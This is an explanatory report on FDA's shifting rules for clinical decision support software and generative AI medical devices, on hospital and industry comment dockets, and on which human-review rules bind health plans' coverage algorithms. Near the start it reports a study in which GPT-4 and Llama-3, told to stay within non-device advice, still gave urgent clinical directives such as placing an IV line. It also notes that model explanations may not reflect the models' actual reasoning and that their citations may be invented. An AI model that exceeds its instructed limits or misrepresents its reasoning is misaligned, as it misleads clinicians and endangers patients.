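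Gary Weissman, Toni Mankowitz and Genevieve Kanter tested two such models, GPT-4 and Llama-3, in a March 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. Weissman described the method in a Penn LDI interview, *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*. The researchers wrote prompts in which a clinician entered details of a medical case, asked for advice, and then asked again as the patient's condition changed. They also gave the models one or more examples of replies that would count as non-device support under FDA's guidance. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, they ran every combination of inputs five times and measured how often the replies met the criteria.

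Despite the examples, both models gave advice that would qualify them as devices across a broad range of clinical settings, especially in urgent scenarios. For a patient with a likely cardiac arrest, both recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, which a bystander could reasonably do. But both also recommended supplemental oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested placing an intravenous line, which is a job for a trained clinician.

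In the study, prompt instructions did not reliably keep these two models on the non-device side of the boundary. The study used simulated cases and models that are now old, so its results don't show how often current models would behave this way. It also predates the 2026 guidance, under which some replies that offered a single recommendation might qualify for enforcement discretion, but urgent advice would still fail the independent review criterion.

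The legal definition of a device depends on intended use, so a chatbot does not become one just by producing device-like output. Weissman notes that most language models carry disclaimers against using them for clinical decisions, but clinicians use them that way anyway. A general-purpose model can therefore give a doctor the same urgent advice as a regulated product without going through FDA review.

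FDA assumes that a clinician cannot adequately review advice in a time-critical emergency, but Weissman also argues that neither a "time critical emergency" nor understanding the basis for a recommendation is clearly defined. This is a fair objection to the 24-hour example, since the urgency of a recommendation does not determine how easy it is to check.

Even when the doctor has time, whether a language model can meet the independent review criterion is debatable. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026), a paper on liability for misdiagnosis, argues that it cannot. The model's answer comes from a long series of word probabilities that no clinician can inspect, and any explanation it gives is also generated text, which may not reflect how it reached the answer. Its citations may be invented, or real but not supportive of the claim.

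The point about citations is the stronger one. FDA asks for a plain-language summary of the method, the data and the test results, along with relevant facts about the patient, but not for access to the model's internal calculations. A doctor can check a recommended dose against a guideline without knowing how the software produced it. If the citation is misleading, that check fails unless the doctor opens the source, which busy doctors may not do. A language model might satisfy the criterion if it reliably showed the relevant guideline passage beside each recommendation, but its maker would have to demonstrate that it does.

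FDA has not settled how it will treat these products. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them using generative AI. In the same article, Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, said that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", with companies focusing on administrative tasks or on following established guidelines.

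FDA's August 2026 discussion paper proposes to rank generative AI devices by what the software does, from supplying information to acting on its own, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that this leaves open the prior question of which functions are devices. FDA notes that some agentic systems, which plan and carry out several steps on their own, may fall outside device regulation. FDA's introductory web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The January 2026 criteria still apply for now.

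### Software for patients and software that hospitals build

Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers does not qualify for the decision support exclusion, because its users are not health care professionals. FDA states that such software meets the definition of a device, and gives the example of a program that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from planned meals, activity and blood sugar. However, FDA does not actively regulate everything in this category, and it applies separate policies to low-risk products.

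Gonzalez and Newberger report that FDA widened one of these policies, on general wellness, in January 2026. A wearable product may now estimate blood pressure without FDA review if it is intended solely for wellness and meets certain safety conditions. The product may suggest that a user consult a professional, but it may not tell the user that the reading is abnormal. The lawyers expect this to confuse people. The user also has to decide whether to involve a clinician without knowing why the product suggested it.

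Consumer chatbots raise the same problem on a larger scale. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to help people understand test results and prepare for appointments, using health records that they upload. Its website says the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. In *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), an opinion article from the Petrie-Flom Center, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that this disclaimer should not determine the product's intended use. FDA can also consider how the product is designed and distributed, and what the maker knows about how customers use it. Martin and Peile argue that if OpenAI knows people will ask for diagnoses and does not prevent it, diagnosis is part of the intended use.

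The argument is plausible for a product that interprets a named person's medical records. It is less convincing for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject, since the same reasoning could make a search engine a medical device. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under FDA's purview. As a result, a patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain may get an answer that no clinician has reviewed, from software that FDA has not reviewed, while a sepsis alert that goes to a trained nurse is a regulated device.

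The four criteria do not depend on who wrote the software, so a sepsis alarm built by a hospital's own staff fails them just as a vendor's would. They do not settle which manufacturer duties, if any, FDA would apply to the hospital, and the guidance leaves the requirements for device functions to other documents. An analyst should therefore list a hospital's own tools on the map, classify them the same way, and ask the hospital for its legal basis for using any that are devices.

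European law gives more weight to the distinction between using software in-house and placing it on the market. *The AMPEL Platform* (2026), a proposal for sharing decision support software among health care facilities, concludes that a hospital can publish its in-house system as open-source code if it withholds the module that feeds in patient data. Without that module, the published software no longer qualifies as a medical device placed on the market. Another hospital could then add its own module, but it would take on much of the responsibility for checking that the finished system works.

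American hospitals already do some of this checking. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres examine AI tools closely before using them, but that it remains unclear who must make sure the tools keep working. Owens thinks vendors should be responsible for that, but says they do not always do it. A hospital that develops its own tools has no outside vendor to hold responsible.

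## How the FDA boundary moved, and what the comment dockets asked for

The antibiotic program in the pneumonia case recommends one drug. Under FDA's 2022 guidance, it was a regulated device. Under the 2026 guidance, it is still a device, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one drug is appropriate. FDA changed its explanation of the four criteria, while the program and the statute stayed the same. It has now published five versions of that explanation.

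| Date | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| December 13, 2016 | 21st Century Cures Act | Statute, with the four criteria |
| December 8, 2017 | First draft guidance | Never took effect; comments due February 6, 2018 |
| September 27, 2019 | Second draft guidance | Never took effect |
| September 28, 2022 | Final guidance | Replaced in January 2026 |
| January 6, 2026 | Revised final guidance | Replaced after 23 days |
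| January 29, 2026 | Revised final guidance | Current |

FDA's web page for the guidance gives the date only as "January 2026", which fits two different texts, so a compliance file should record the day as well. The exact date also matters when using law firms' summaries. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) came out on January 20, so its page references are to a document that FDA replaced nine days later.

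### From the Cures Act to the 2022 guidance

FDA published its first draft a year after Congress passed the Cures Act. The official notice, *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software* (2017), divided decision support into software that is not a device, software that may be a device but that FDA did not intend to regulate, and software on which FDA would focus its oversight. FDA's approach to the middle group resembles the enforcement discretion it now applies to single recommendations. The draft also covered programs for patients and caregivers.

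FDA issued its second draft guidance on decision support software in September 2019. On the same day, according to Hall Render's *FDA Requests Input on Non-Device Software Functions and Patient Safety* (2026), it issued final guidance on how the Cures Act changed its existing software policies. It finalized the decision support guidance three years later.

The 2019 draft borrowed a test from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. The Federation of American Hospitals (2019), which represents more than 1,000 investor-owned or managed hospitals, quoted the test at length in its reply. Software "informed" a doctor's management of a patient if it would not trigger immediate or near-term action and was not necessary to the decision. Software "drove" management if clinicians would use it to help treat or diagnose, sort patients by urgency, or spot early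 signs of disease. FDA proposed that only software that informed management could meet the recommendations criterion. A program that predicted a patient's risk of a disease to help doctors diagnose it drove management, so it remained a device.

FDA abandoned this test in its final 2022 guidance, as Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device?* (2022) explains. Under the new reading, software failed the recommendations criterion if it gave a specific output or directive, supported time-critical decisions, or replaced or directed the clinician's judgment.

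FDA explained its reasons in the 2022 guidance, which is transcribed in Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), despite the year in that title. FDA reasoned that a clinician who sees one answer is more likely to accept it, and less likely to look for other information, than one who sees a list. Urgent decisions increase automation bias because they leave the clinician too little time to consider anything else. FDA therefore concluded that software that gives a single answer, or that is used for urgent decisions, was not merely supporting or providing recommendations. A ranked list of treatments for atrial fibrillation met the criterion, but a program that named one treatment did not. By the same reasoning, a risk score for one disease was a specific output.

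The 2022 guidance also required that any patient information used by non-device software be of a type that clinicians normally exchange in a clinical conversation. An accurate new genetic marker might still fail this requirement because doctors did not yet discuss it.

Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* concluded that FDA had significantly narrowed the exemption since the 2019 draft. The change also raised a procedural problem because FDA had consulted on the difference between informing and driving care, then adopted a different reading in the final text, which the hospitals could not have addressed in their 2019 letters.

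### What changed in January 2026

| Issue | 2019 draft | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single outputs | No separate test; the question was whether software informed or drove care | Fail the recommendations criterion | Still fail it, but FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is appropriate |
| Risk scores | Device if they help diagnosis by predicting disease | Device if the score is a specific output | FDA does not enforce against some longer-term scores; a score for the next 24 hours is a regulated device |
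| Time-critical use | Information that triggers near-term action does more than inform | Fails the recommendations criterion | Counts mainly against the independent review criterion |
| Automation bias | Not part of the inform-or-drive test | FDA's reason for excluding single outputs and urgent use | FDA considers it under independent review |

In the 2022 guidance, FDA justified its rule on single outputs by warning that users might accept them uncritically. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that FDA has removed the explanatory passage about a "single, specific, selected output" but kept the rule. Covington stresses that FDA did not change its interpretation of the statute. FDA kept a reading that many people thought went beyond what Congress intended, but it removed much of the reasoning and promised not to apply that reading in some cases.

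FDA's treatment of urgency is also inconsistent. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* notes that FDA removed its discussion of time-critical decisions from the recommendations criterion. But National Law Review found at least one place where FDA still indicates that time-critical software fails that criterion, and suggested that this may be an oversight. The sepsis alert is a device whether or not it is an oversight.

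Two smaller changes in FDA's current guidance widened the carve-out. The guidance now allows routine vital signs, and a test of accepted sources has replaced the condition that clinicians normally discuss the information.

### How to read a comment docket

A comment docket is the public file in which an agency collects written submissions. FDA has used the same docket for its decision support guidance, FDA-2017-D-6569, since the first draft. In that number, 2017 is the year FDA opened the docket, and D marks it as a guidance docket (N marks a notice and P a petition). People can comment on guidance at any time, so the docket holds comments on several versions of the guidance. FDA warns that it may not act on a comment until it next revises the document.

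To find out whether a submission had any effect, a reader can:

1. match the letter to the version it addresses;
2. restate each request as a change to particular words;
3. look in the next version for those words or a substitute;
4. record whether FDA adopted the request, refused it, or replaced the disputed text with something else.

The American Hospital Association (2019), which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organisations, wrote to FDA on December 20, 2019, a day after the Federation. Both letters concern the second draft. The table shows what happened to their main requests in the later texts.

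| Request in December 2019 | Who asked | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt software that analyses data after a regulated device has produced it | Both associations | Partly adopted: single results are medical information, but repeated readings can be a pattern | Partly adopted: routine vital signs from separate encounters are also generally acceptable |
| Drop the distinction between informing and driving care | Both associations | Replaced with limits on specific outputs and urgent use | Those limits remain in part, with enforcement discretion for some single outputs |
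| Treat predictions of disease as recommendations | Both associations | Refused for specific outputs | FDA does not enforce against some longer-term scores |
| Accept explanations behind a link, whether or not the clinician opens them | Both associations | No duty on the clinician to open them | No duty on the clinician to open them |
| Use formal rulemaking if FDA keeps this approach | Federation of American Hospitals | Refused | Refused |

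In the second row, FDA removed the word "drive" from the 2022 text, as the American Hospital Association had asked, but rejected much of the association's argument. The association had objected that almost all decision support aims to prompt a clinician to consider acting, sometimes urgently. FDA excluded time-critical software from the exemption altogether, which was a clearer rule but no closer to what the association wanted.

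In its request about data, the Federation accepted that FDA should check the instruments that turn a patient's body signals into numbers. It argued that software that later combines those numbers does the same job whether they come from an old record or a live monitor, so only the original measurement needs regulation. But a correct measurement doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. The sepsis program could receive accurate blood pressure readings and still miss the patient's sepsis.

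The fourth row matters most for human review. Both associations wanted FDA to accept an explanation as long as the clinician could reach it, "regardless of whether it is actually accessed", in the Federation's words. The Federation also opposed any requirement to confirm each time that clinicians had read the information. This position has practical support, because clinicians would probably click through a compulsory confirmation box without reading much. The statute also supports it, since the independent review criterion concerns what the maker intends the software to enable.

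But the Federation added that clinicians often "rely significantly" on algorithms for complex calculations, such as drug doses, that they could do themselves but typically don't. It offered this as a reason not to require that clinicians be able to reproduce the model. It is also evidence, from an organisation that supports a broad exemption, that clinicians who can check a result may not routinely do so, and FDA never required proof that they did.

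The Federation based its request for rulemaking partly on an October 2019 executive order in which President Trump directed agencies not to regulate the public through non-binding guidance. President Biden revoked that order in January 2021. The choice between a rule and guidance still matters, because an agency must respond to significant comments when it makes a binding rule. FDA has no such duty for guidance, so readers of the docket usually have to infer its reasons from the next version of the text.

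Neither letter mentions the software that insurers use to decide coverage. Payers have little reason to comment on this docket, because software that only advises on payment is probably outside the device definition. Patients and safety groups have a stronger interest in what FDA exempts, but their submissions are harder to find than those of trade associations, which post their letters on their own websites. Searching the web is therefore a poor substitute for reading the docket. The docket is also incomplete, because FDA publishes only redacted copies of comments that contain confidential information.

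Safety groups also address FDA outside the decision support docket. In *Testimony before the FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health*, Robert Steinbrook (2024) spoke for the consumer group Public Citizen at an advisory committee meeting on generative AI devices. He asked FDA to require that patients and professionals be told whenever health care settings use generative AI, and that training data reflect the patients a device will serve.

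### The dispute over single recommendations

A citizen petition is a formal request that FDA issue, change or withdraw a regulation, order or other administrative action. Unlike a comment on guidance, it requires the agency to reply. In 2023 the CDS Coalition, an industry group, and Barbara Evans, a law professor, each petitioned FDA over its 2022 guidance. The dispute was over how narrowly FDA could read the statute. The wording of the recommendations criterion helps explain the objection to FDA's rule on single outputs.

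Congress excluded software that supports or provides "recommendations" to a professional. Covington explains that FDA appeared in 2022 to put significant weight on the plural, so that software giving only one recommendation fell outside the exclusion. The plural is a weak basis for a rule. Under federal law, plural words in a statute include the singular unless the context indicates otherwise, and in ordinary usage a doctor who proposes one treatment has still made a recommendation.

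The Federation had anticipated part of this argument in 2019, before FDA announced its rule on single outputs. It quoted a dictionary definition of a recommendation as "a suggestion or proposal as to the best course of action". It argued that software only recommends, however strongly, as long as a human makes the decision. In its view, FDA should regulate a program under this criterion only if the program dictates the next test or treatment without a reasonable opportunity for clinical judgment.

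FDA replied, in effect, that a person can hold the final decision and still defer to the machine. On this view, the relevant fact about the antibiotic program is how the doctor is likely to behave when a single drug appears on the screen. That is a reasonable safety concern, and the Federation's own remarks on reliance support it, but the recommendations criterion does not mention reliance or urgency. The independent review criterion does mention reliance, so FDA's concern has had more support in the statute since the agency moved automation bias to that criterion in 2026.

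The critics' reading also has a drawback. If every program in which a human makes the final decision counts as providing only recommendations, that criterion excludes almost nothing, and patients depend on the independent review criterion, which doesn't require an actual review.

The request for more room for single recommendations has moved through FDA's texts in this order:

- In 2022 FDA stated that software giving a specific output failed the recommendations criterion.
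- In 2023 the two petitions challenged the guidance.
- In January 2026 FDA kept the rule but announced enforcement discretion where only one option is clinically appropriate.
- In August 2026 the American Hospital Association asked FDA to make that policy permanent.

The order of events alone does not show that the petitions caused the change. FDA revised the guidance without first seeking public comment, and other critics had made similar objections. The new policy gives developers much of the practical result the petitions sought without accepting their legal argument.

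In its August letter, *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input* (2026), the American Hospital Association asks FDA to write the flexibility into its guidance "rather than treating it as enforcement discretion". This would help developers, because software that FDA recognised as meeting the criterion would no longer be a device and would gain the procedural protection of section 520(o). But FDA could revise its reading in a later guidance document, as it did in 2022, and only Congress could make the reading reasonably permanent.

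### What FDA knows about harm

The Cures Act requires a report every two years on the health risks and benefits of the software it excluded. According to Hall Render's summary of the December 2024 report, FDA found that the available information generally reflected more benefit than risk to patients, but acknowledged that harmful events might be underrepresented because nobody has to report them for non-device software.

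That caveat weakens the finding considerably. When Congress took software out of the device definition, it also removed the duty to report injuries to FDA. The absence of reports could therefore mean that the software is very safe or that it causes harm nobody has traced to it. Benefits are easier to find because makers and hospitals have good reasons to publish them.

The gap also makes it harder for the government to reverse an exclusion. To do so, it must find that serious harm is likely, and the exclusion has removed one of the main ways of collecting the evidence it needs.

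FDA began preparing its 2026 report by asking for information in docket FDA-2018-N-1910, which closed to comments on August 13. The agency asked patients, providers, health plans, investors and vendors about risks, benefits and working practices. Hall Render, writing about the request on July 15, suggested that relevant examples may include training, oversight of the software's recommendations, and monitoring for overreliance or alert fatigue (clinicians ignoring alerts because they see too many). A hospital that recorded how often its doctors changed a program's suggestions, and what happened to the patients, could give FDA more information about human review than a product label does.

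The American Hospital Association's submission was mainly about where the boundary should lie. It described decision support as one of many inputs to a clinician's judgment and supported the January policy. It wanted FDA to be stricter on wellness products. It argued that a wearable's suggestion to see a professional is not much use to the patient or the clinician if the product is not allowed to explain why, and asked FDA to clarify or remove that policy.

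The two positions are consistent with safety, since a clinician can question an explained recommendation more easily than an unexplained warning. They also fit the interests of hospitals, which use decision support themselves and would receive the worried patients. The letter contains no figures on errors or injuries from either kind of product, so it adds little to what FDA knows about harm.

The hospitals asked FDA for flexibility and clearer examples, while Steinbrook, in Public Citizen's testimony, asked for disclosure that would let patients know software had played a part in their care. Disclosure would not prove that a doctor had checked the output, but patients would at least know there was something to ask about.

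If the 2026 report identifies significant risks, Hall Render notes, FDA's guidance could change. The two-year timetable makes that report due in December 2026.

### The discussion paper on generative AI

FDA returned to the difference between advice and direction on August 18, 2026, when it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Its 26 questions for the public cover risk, testing before sale, monitoring afterwards, agentic systems, and files in which makers of general-purpose models could submit information to FDA (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*).

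The proposed framework scores a device on two scales. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the first as running through four levels of independence:

- **Non-directive information:** the software informs the user without directing any action.
- **Action-directing information:** the software tells the user what to do.
- **Supervised action:** the software acts under a person's supervision.
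- **Fully autonomous action:** the software acts without supervision.

The other scale runs from limited to severe consequences if someone relies on a wrong output. FDA would expect more evidence the higher a device ranks on each scale. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives two of FDA's examples, a cardiovascular risk score and software that directs a patient to emergency care.

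The boundary between the first two levels looks much like the 2019 one between informing and driving care, and the American Hospital Association's earlier objection applies again. A high risk score contains no instruction, but a doctor may see only one sensible response to it. In 2019 the distinction helped determine whether software was a device, while in the discussion paper it would help determine how much evidence FDA expects for software that is already a device.

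The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in its October 19 letter that FDA should first apply the section 520(o) exclusions to each function and use the scales only to guide risk management and evidence. It feared that a risk grid could become an unofficial classification system.

The Chamber also complained that the first scale gives makers and reviewers no consistent way to place a product. FDA had recognised that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive. The Chamber agreed, but observed that makers learn from this only what will not work, and asked for positive criteria with worked examples from different areas of medicine. The request is fair, because the paired examples in the January guidance usefully show one function on each side of the boundary, and a list of abstract levels does not replace them.

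It also warned that sharp boundaries could encourage makers to design products around the categories instead of the risks. FDA has already faced a version of this problem with its bar on single outputs, which a maker could avoid by adding filler to the list of outputs.

The Chamber also asked FDA to count the harm from both overcautious and falsely reassuring advice. A chatbot that sends everyone with mild chest discomfort to an emergency department will crowd the department and frighten healthy people, while one that tells a person having a heart attack to rest may kill them. The Chamber asked FDA not to assume that software is riskier simply because a patient uses it.

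The Chamber also proposed that the consequences scale account for any human reviewer between the output and the treatment, including the reviewer's qualifications and the urgency of the case. This is sensible in principle, since a pharmacist who checks every suggested dose reduces the danger. But it becomes a problem if FDA requires less of the maker because a reviewer exists and nobody checks whether the reviewer has time to do the work. The independent review criterion already has this weakness for non-device software, and the Chamber's proposal could extend it to devices.

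Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported that provider groups also lobbied FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these products, arguing that makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups have an interest in avoiding liability, but they are right that a doctor at the bedside cannot measure how often a model fails across thousands of patients. A doctor can judge whether an answer fits the patient if the hospital allows time for it, and the maker alone cannot be responsible for providing that time.

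FDA also asked how to test products before they reach patients. The agency described a combination of benchmark tests and clinical confirmation in its announcement of the paper. The Chamber preferred testing defined tasks, such as gathering information about a patient or recognising when to call for help, over a broad finding that a device is "competent". Task-by-task results would also be more useful to hospitals, which have to decide where staff need to check the software most carefully.

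The docket for the paper, FDA-2026-N-7874, closed on October 19. *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the docket drew more than 500 comments, with competing advice on how to regulate the products. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) lists patients, providers and device companies among the commenters. The American Medical Association called for oversight in proportion to risk. Nearly everyone can support that phrase, so a reader comparing submissions learns more from what each group would require for a particular product.

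FDA has not yet turned these comments into policy. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper would "inform the development of future guidance", and Reuter's article of November 3 still described a policy the agency planned to develop. On its page for the discussion paper, FDA leaves open whether it could adopt the ideas under its existing powers or would need new ones from Congress.

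## Finding which review rule binds which health plan

In the map of the pneumonia case, the legal columns are still empty for the three outputs that come from the patients' health plans: the approval of the nursing facility, the predicted length of stay and the reduced payment. FDA probably doesn't regulate any of the three. The reasons are more complicated than most summaries suggest, and they determine whether FDA could ever regulate them.

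### Why coverage software falls outside device regulation

The U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally* defines a device partly by its purpose, including an article "intended for use" in diagnosing, treating, curing or preventing disease. The hospital's sepsis program easily fits this definition. The insurer's program may read the same blood tests, but it may fall outside the definition because its maker sells it to help decide who pays.

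Congress also wrote a separate exclusion for administrative software. Section 520(o)(1)(A), in the U.S. Code, takes software out of the device definition if its maker intends it "for administrative support of a health care facility". Two of the examples it lists, "determination of health benefit eligibility" and "analysis of historical claims data to predict future utilization or cost-effectiveness", resemble an insurer's work.

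Neither phrase fits perfectly. Eligibility usually means whether a person has a benefit, whereas a prior authorization program assesses whether a patient needs a particular treatment. The phrase about claims data suits the length-of-stay program better, provided the program was trained on past claims. Both examples also depend on the opening words about a health care facility. An insurer pays for care that others deliver, so it counts as a facility only if the term is read broadly.

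FDA has not resolved the point. Its *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) quotes the exclusion, adds that the agency has not historically considered most of these functions to be devices, and then discusses laboratory systems. FDA's *Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices* includes programs that determine billing codes, process insurance claims or search claims for fraud. These programs resemble the software that reduced the hospital's payment, but none of them determines medical necessity. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), FDA does not typically regulate AI for administrative tasks unless its intended use brings it under the agency's authority.

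Which of the two reasons excludes a program affects whether the government can regulate it again. The government can bring some excluded software back under regulation by finding that it is reasonably likely to cause serious harm. The U.S. Code gives that power only for patient records, the transfer and display of laboratory data, and clinical decision support, not for administrative software. A footnote in FDA's 2019 guidance describes the power as covering administrative software, but guidance cannot add to the statute. The remaining way to regulate administrative software is through a provision that preserves FDA's authority over anything that meets the criteria for class III, the highest-risk class of device.

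If an insurer is not a health care facility, the exclusion does not apply, and only the general definition of a device keeps its software outside FDA regulation. FDA could then reconsider what "intended for use" means without making a finding of harm.

### Oliva's case for FDA jurisdiction

The law professor Jennifer Oliva thinks FDA could already regulate these programs, as she explains in *Regulating Healthcare Coverage Algorithms* (Oliva (2025), *Indiana Law Journal*). The Regulatory Review's *Algorithms Deny Humans Health Care* outlines her reasoning. She argues that software that accepts or declines coverage in effect makes a treatment decision, so it meets the definition of a device. It doesn't qualify for the exclusion for clinical decision support, because that requires the maker to disclose the program's inputs and the basis for its output, which insurers treat as trade secrets.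 Even if an insurer disclosed them, FDA could still regulate the software, because wrongful refusals are reasonably likely to have serious health consequences.

The first step matters most. A refusal of coverage often settles whether a patient gets treatment, and The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care* cites a 2024 survey in which 82 per cent of physicians said delays can lead patients to abandon treatment. Physicians are not neutral about prior authorization, but the claim is believable.

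*AI & Health Insurance*, Oliva's slides on regulating these tools, includes two arguments against treating coverage programs as medical devices. The first is that the programs merely assist the insurer and do not generate treatment decisions. This is weak, since clinical decision support also merely assists, and the FDA regulates plenty of it. The second, that insurers use the programs outside clinical care, is harder to answer. A refusal affects treatment by withholding money, but if that effect were enough to make software a device, a hospital's pricing program might be one too.

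The later steps don't fix the problem with the first. Software that fails the decision support exclusion is a device only if it also meets the general definition, so secrecy alone cannot bring it under FDA's authority. The harm exception would apply only after FDA completed the formal procedure in section 520(o), and it would not apply if a court decided that the administrative exclusion covered insurers.

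In *How artificial intelligence controls your health insurance coverage*, Oliva concedes that Congress may need to amend the definition of a medical device before FDA can act, because insurance algorithms are not used to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Regulatory Review describes her two options: FDA could read "intended use" to include software that acts as a gatekeeper to treatment, or Congress could name coverage software in the statute. Amending the statute is much safer, because a broader reading would invite a lawsuit from the first insurer it affected, and the wording of the definition would favour the insurer.

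Despite these objections, her proposal has a practical advantage. FDA regulates a product regardless of who buys it, so the software in both patients' plans would have to meet the same accuracy test. But as with the sepsis alert, classifying the software as a device wouldn't require a person to review each file. That requirement has to come from the rules on health plans.

### Who must review a refusal

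The first step is to identify the type of plan, because the federal rules differ by plan type on who reviews a refusal and when.

| Plan | Reviewer | When the duty applies | Enforcer | People covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | Physician or other professional with suitable expertise | Before the plan refuses care as not medically necessary | CMS | About 34 million in 2025, roughly half of Medicare |
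| Traditional Medicare | In the six-state AI pilot, a licensed clinician | Before a contractor refuses a request | CMS | The other half of Medicare, though the pilot affects only some of them |
| Medicaid managed care | "An individual" with appropriate expertise | When the plan decides to deny a service | State Medicaid agency and CMS | Roughly three-quarters of people in Medicaid |
| State-regulated insurance | Depends on the state | Depends on the state; federal law guarantees appeals | State insurance regulators, and the Department of Labor for employer plans | About 29 per cent of workers with employer coverage, and people who buy their own |
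| Self-funded employer plan | A health professional, whom the plan must consult | Only on appeal, if the refusal rests on medical judgment | Department of Labor, and patients who sue | About 71 per cent of workers with employer coverage |

The employer shares come from KFF's 2026 survey, which included state and local government employers. ERISA does not cover those employers' plans, so the share of workers in self-funded plans subject to ERISA is somewhat lower.

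**Medicare Advantage.** Oliva reports that federal inspectors sampled 430 of these plans' denials from one week and estimated that 13 per cent of prior authorization denials broke Medicare's rules. After this study, CMS issued a stricter rule in April 2023, which took effect in January 2024. It requires professional review of denials, and plans must base each decision on the patient's own circumstances and publish their internal coverage criteria.

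In February 2024 guidance, CMS applied the rule to the kind of prediction in the pneumonia case. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need a nursing facility, but it may not end coverage on the prediction alone and must reassess the patient first. This requirement is unusually specific for a rule on algorithms, and an auditor can check it by looking for an assessment dated shortly before the notice that coverage will end.

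A health plan can fulfil its duty to consider individual circumstances only if it receives enough information about them. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) gives a worked example of a prior authorization request that arrives as diagnosis codes and supporting documents. The insurer approves the request when its system receives the full list of possible diagnoses with their probabilities and calculates a risk of 5.57 per cent. But the two diagnoses coded on the request, gastroesophageal disease and musculoskeletal pain, account for only 70 per cent of the probability. An insurer's program could correctly apply its coverage rule to those two codes and still overlook the conditions that worried the doctor.

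The rule also leaves the reviewer's role vague. Oliva asks how much freedom the reviewer has to overrule the algorithm and whether they must understand how it works. CMS has given plans little guidance on either question. Mello and colleagues add that the rules do not require plans to have any process to ensure compliance. In 2024 CMS proposed further rules on bias and discrimination in Medicare Advantage plans' use of AI, but the Trump administration did not finalise them, according to KFF.

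A second CMS rule, from February 2024, covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program and plans on the federal marketplace. It leaves out prescription drugs and most employer plans. Covered plans must answer prior authorization requests within set times, give a specific reason for each refusal and publish figures on their decisions. A specific reason is useful evidence of review because a reviewer who read the file should be able to give one. Oliva points out that the deadlines may push plans towards more automation and less human oversight.

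**Medicaid managed care.** Most states pay private companies to run much of their Medicaid coverage. Federal regulations require these companies to have "an individual" with appropriate expertise make any decision to deny a service, according to KFF, though the regulations do not mention AI. On its face, this is stricter than the Medicare Advantage rule, which requires a professional to review the denial but not to make it.

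The difference may shrink in practice, because a nurse who opens a file, sees a recommendation to deny and clicks a button has arguably made the decision, and the regulation sets no minimum for what making a decision involves. It also does not name a profession, so the reviewer's qualifications depend on what counts as appropriate expertise for the patient's needs. The Medicaid and CHIP Payment and Access Commission, which advises Congress, has issued draft recommendations on automation in Medicaid prior authorization. Until regulations address the subject, a state's contract with the company is the best place to look for a more precise duty.

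**State-regulated insurance.** Both federal and state rules apply to insurance that people buy themselves or that their employer buys for them. Federal law sets only a minimum of an internal appeal followed by external review. Some states also require a clinician to decide refusals. Other states often rely on guidance instead of legislation. KFF counted at least 25 states that, by early April 2026, had issued guidance based on a model bulletin from NAIC.

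That bulletin states that insurers' decisions made with AI must comply with existing insurance law, and that regulators may ask how a system works and how it has been tested. It is a governance document, and a state can adopt it without giving patients a right to a human reviewer. An analyst who finds the bulletin on a regulator's website still has to look for a statute that creates that right.

**Self-funded employer plans.** ERISA requires these plans to give a "full and fair" review of claims they have refused. Under the Department of Labor's claims regulation, a patient who appeals is entitled to a new review by someone who did not make the original decision and does not report to the person who did. If the refusal rested on medical judgment, the plan must consult a health professional with suitable training. The regulation has no equivalent requirement for the first decision, so software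 may issue the initial refusal.

This timing matters because people appeal only one in 500 denials, according to Oliva. A protection that starts on appeal therefore misses nearly everyone whose claim a plan refuses, although those who do appeal get a stronger review than a signature on a list of denials.

ERISA also makes employers fiduciaries, who must act in the interest of the people in the plan and monitor the companies they hire. In theory, an employer that ignored a careless administrator could be liable, but KFF reports that fiduciary standards have rarely been applied to health plans and that employees who sued their employers over them have not succeeded so far. The Department of Labor did act against one large administrator, which it accused of denying claims in bulk without evaluating them individually, and the case was settled.

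Many insurers pledged in 2025 that medical professionals would review prior authorization denials involving clinical questions. If an insurer applies that pledge to the employer plans it administers, patients in those plans may get the review, but it depends on the company's promise, whereas a federal rule requires it for Medicare Advantage members.

### The WISeR pilot in traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare used to avoid prior authorization almost entirely. If the woman in the pneumonia case had stayed in it, the hospital would not have needed approval for her nursing facility. In January 2026, CMS began testing a different approach, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Tahir reports that it applies to 13 services the administration considers prone to fraud or misuse, including epidural injections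 for back pain.

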